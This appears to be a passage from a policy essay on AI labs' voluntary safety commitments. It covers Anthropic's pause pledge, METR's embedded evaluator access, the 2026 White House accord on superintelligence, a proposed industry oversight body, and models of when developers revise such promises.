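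Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training a new model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. This is a smaller promise, and one it could keep or break every few months. Safety work is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts. Amodei wants Congress to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days. The difference gives a rough idea of how much longer a wait Anthropic would accept if its rivals had to match it, although a company may ask lawmakers for more than it expects to get.

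### Evaluators inside the company

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators. That promise is easier to check than a promise to pause, because the evaluators can say whether each company kept it.

In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems similar to what its own risk assessment teams have, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR employees as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing the redacted material.

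The negotiations were harder than the announcement suggests. Days earlier, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Even under the final terms, METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. The architecture may matter for safety, as the dispute over Astra's looped design showed.

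Most of the other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR was the only evaluator in the third tier in October. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, was in the first tier and reviewed one chapter of a risk report. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz concludes that the companies have not fully kept the promise, because they still have intellectual property to hide and full access is expensive and annoying. He still thinks they are doing good by letting evaluators in.

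METR's published estimate of Anthropic's speed suggests that METR's access is producing information rivals could use. If Anthropic withdrew that access, METR could report it, so Anthropic could not easily break its promise of access in secret. It is less clear what Anthropic would lose by breaking the promise openly. The companies also choose their own evaluators, so rivals will still have doubts about the evaluators' independence.

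### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of protection. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, and a separate internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee makes sure the company fixes any problems.

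The accord is voluntary and creates no legal requirements. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both comply while applying very different standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing.

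The accord is closer to the case in the shared-stock example where each developer commits to its own plan than to the case where they choose jointly. It commits companies to procedures but doesn't specify how much safety those procedures must produce. If safety decays quickly, even perfect compliance with such a promise might add little. The accord could still do more than the example suggests if customers or staff punish neglect that audits expose, or if the companies agree on demanding standards at the regular meetings they have promised to hold.

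Ya Libnan reported that two months later there were no new laws and no real enforcement. That is too short a time to judge the audits, but the companies don't seem to think voluntary promises are enough. Amodei wrote in his second essay that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said there was no way forward without regulation.

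An industry body could provide some of the missing enforcement without waiting for government inspectors. Hassabis proposed one in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which American brokers use to police each other. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models before release.

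In a forum post, Mark proposes a version supervised by a government agency. Every member company would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. Industry fees would let it pay market wages, and safety staff on loan from the companies would help write its audit rules. If it could require expert red-teaming before release and punish members that skipped it, it would serve as the outside institution in Han and colleagues' model. Companies might capture it, but Mark replies that they already influence policy through lobbying that the public can't see.

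### When a developer should revise its promise

Anthropic's defence of its February change has some support in the models. In the shared-stock example with fast decay, a developer that keeps the agreement alone gets 1.68 a year, less than the 1.80 it would get if both abandoned it. Its rival would also contribute less in response. If one developer permanently contributed one more unit a year, the other would eventually cut its contribution by 0.63 at a δ of 0.2, offsetting most of the increase, but by only 0.15 at a δ of 0.7. A promise kept by one developer alone therefore protects people better when safety decays quickly, but that developer still bears the whole burden of keeping it.

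An unconditional promise never to race again can also remove the threat that keeps a rival careful. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibria, each firm holds back partly because the other could start racing again.

These arguments justify a promise that depends on how rivals behave, but Anthropic's new condition depends on its lead. Suppose two developers are equally advanced and equally careful. Neither has a significant lead, so under a rule like Anthropic's both could go ahead with a dangerous model. If each had promised to wait as long as the other did, both would wait. Tech Trenches describes a later Anthropic pledge, from June 2026, to slow down if every rival did too. It dismisses the pledge as one the company would never have to keep, since at least one rival was bound to refuse. A condition that a single holdout can defeat is too easy to escape, and a more useful one might require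 only the two or three closest competitors to slow down too.

Competition also can't excuse every revision. Anthropic didn't blame rivals for the change to its ASL-4 commitment. A revision that makes sense for a company can still be bad for the public, which bears much of the harm from an accident and has no say in the change. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the companies are to blame for the race itself, because they could have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

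Depreciation makes it harder to recognise when a developer is retreating from a safety promise. A promise to run a particular test becomes empty once every model passes it, so a responsible developer has to update its policy occasionally. A developer that wants to do less can also rewrite its policy, and outsiders may not be able to tell the two apart. The temptation to retreat is greatest when safety depreciates fastest, because a company that had promised to maintain a fixed stock of safety would then have to spend much more to keep its promise. An embedded evaluator could help by reporting whether the new policy protects as well as the old one did when first adopted.

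Even if every American developer kept its promise, this could gain only limited time. Amodei puts their lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and would therefore probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.
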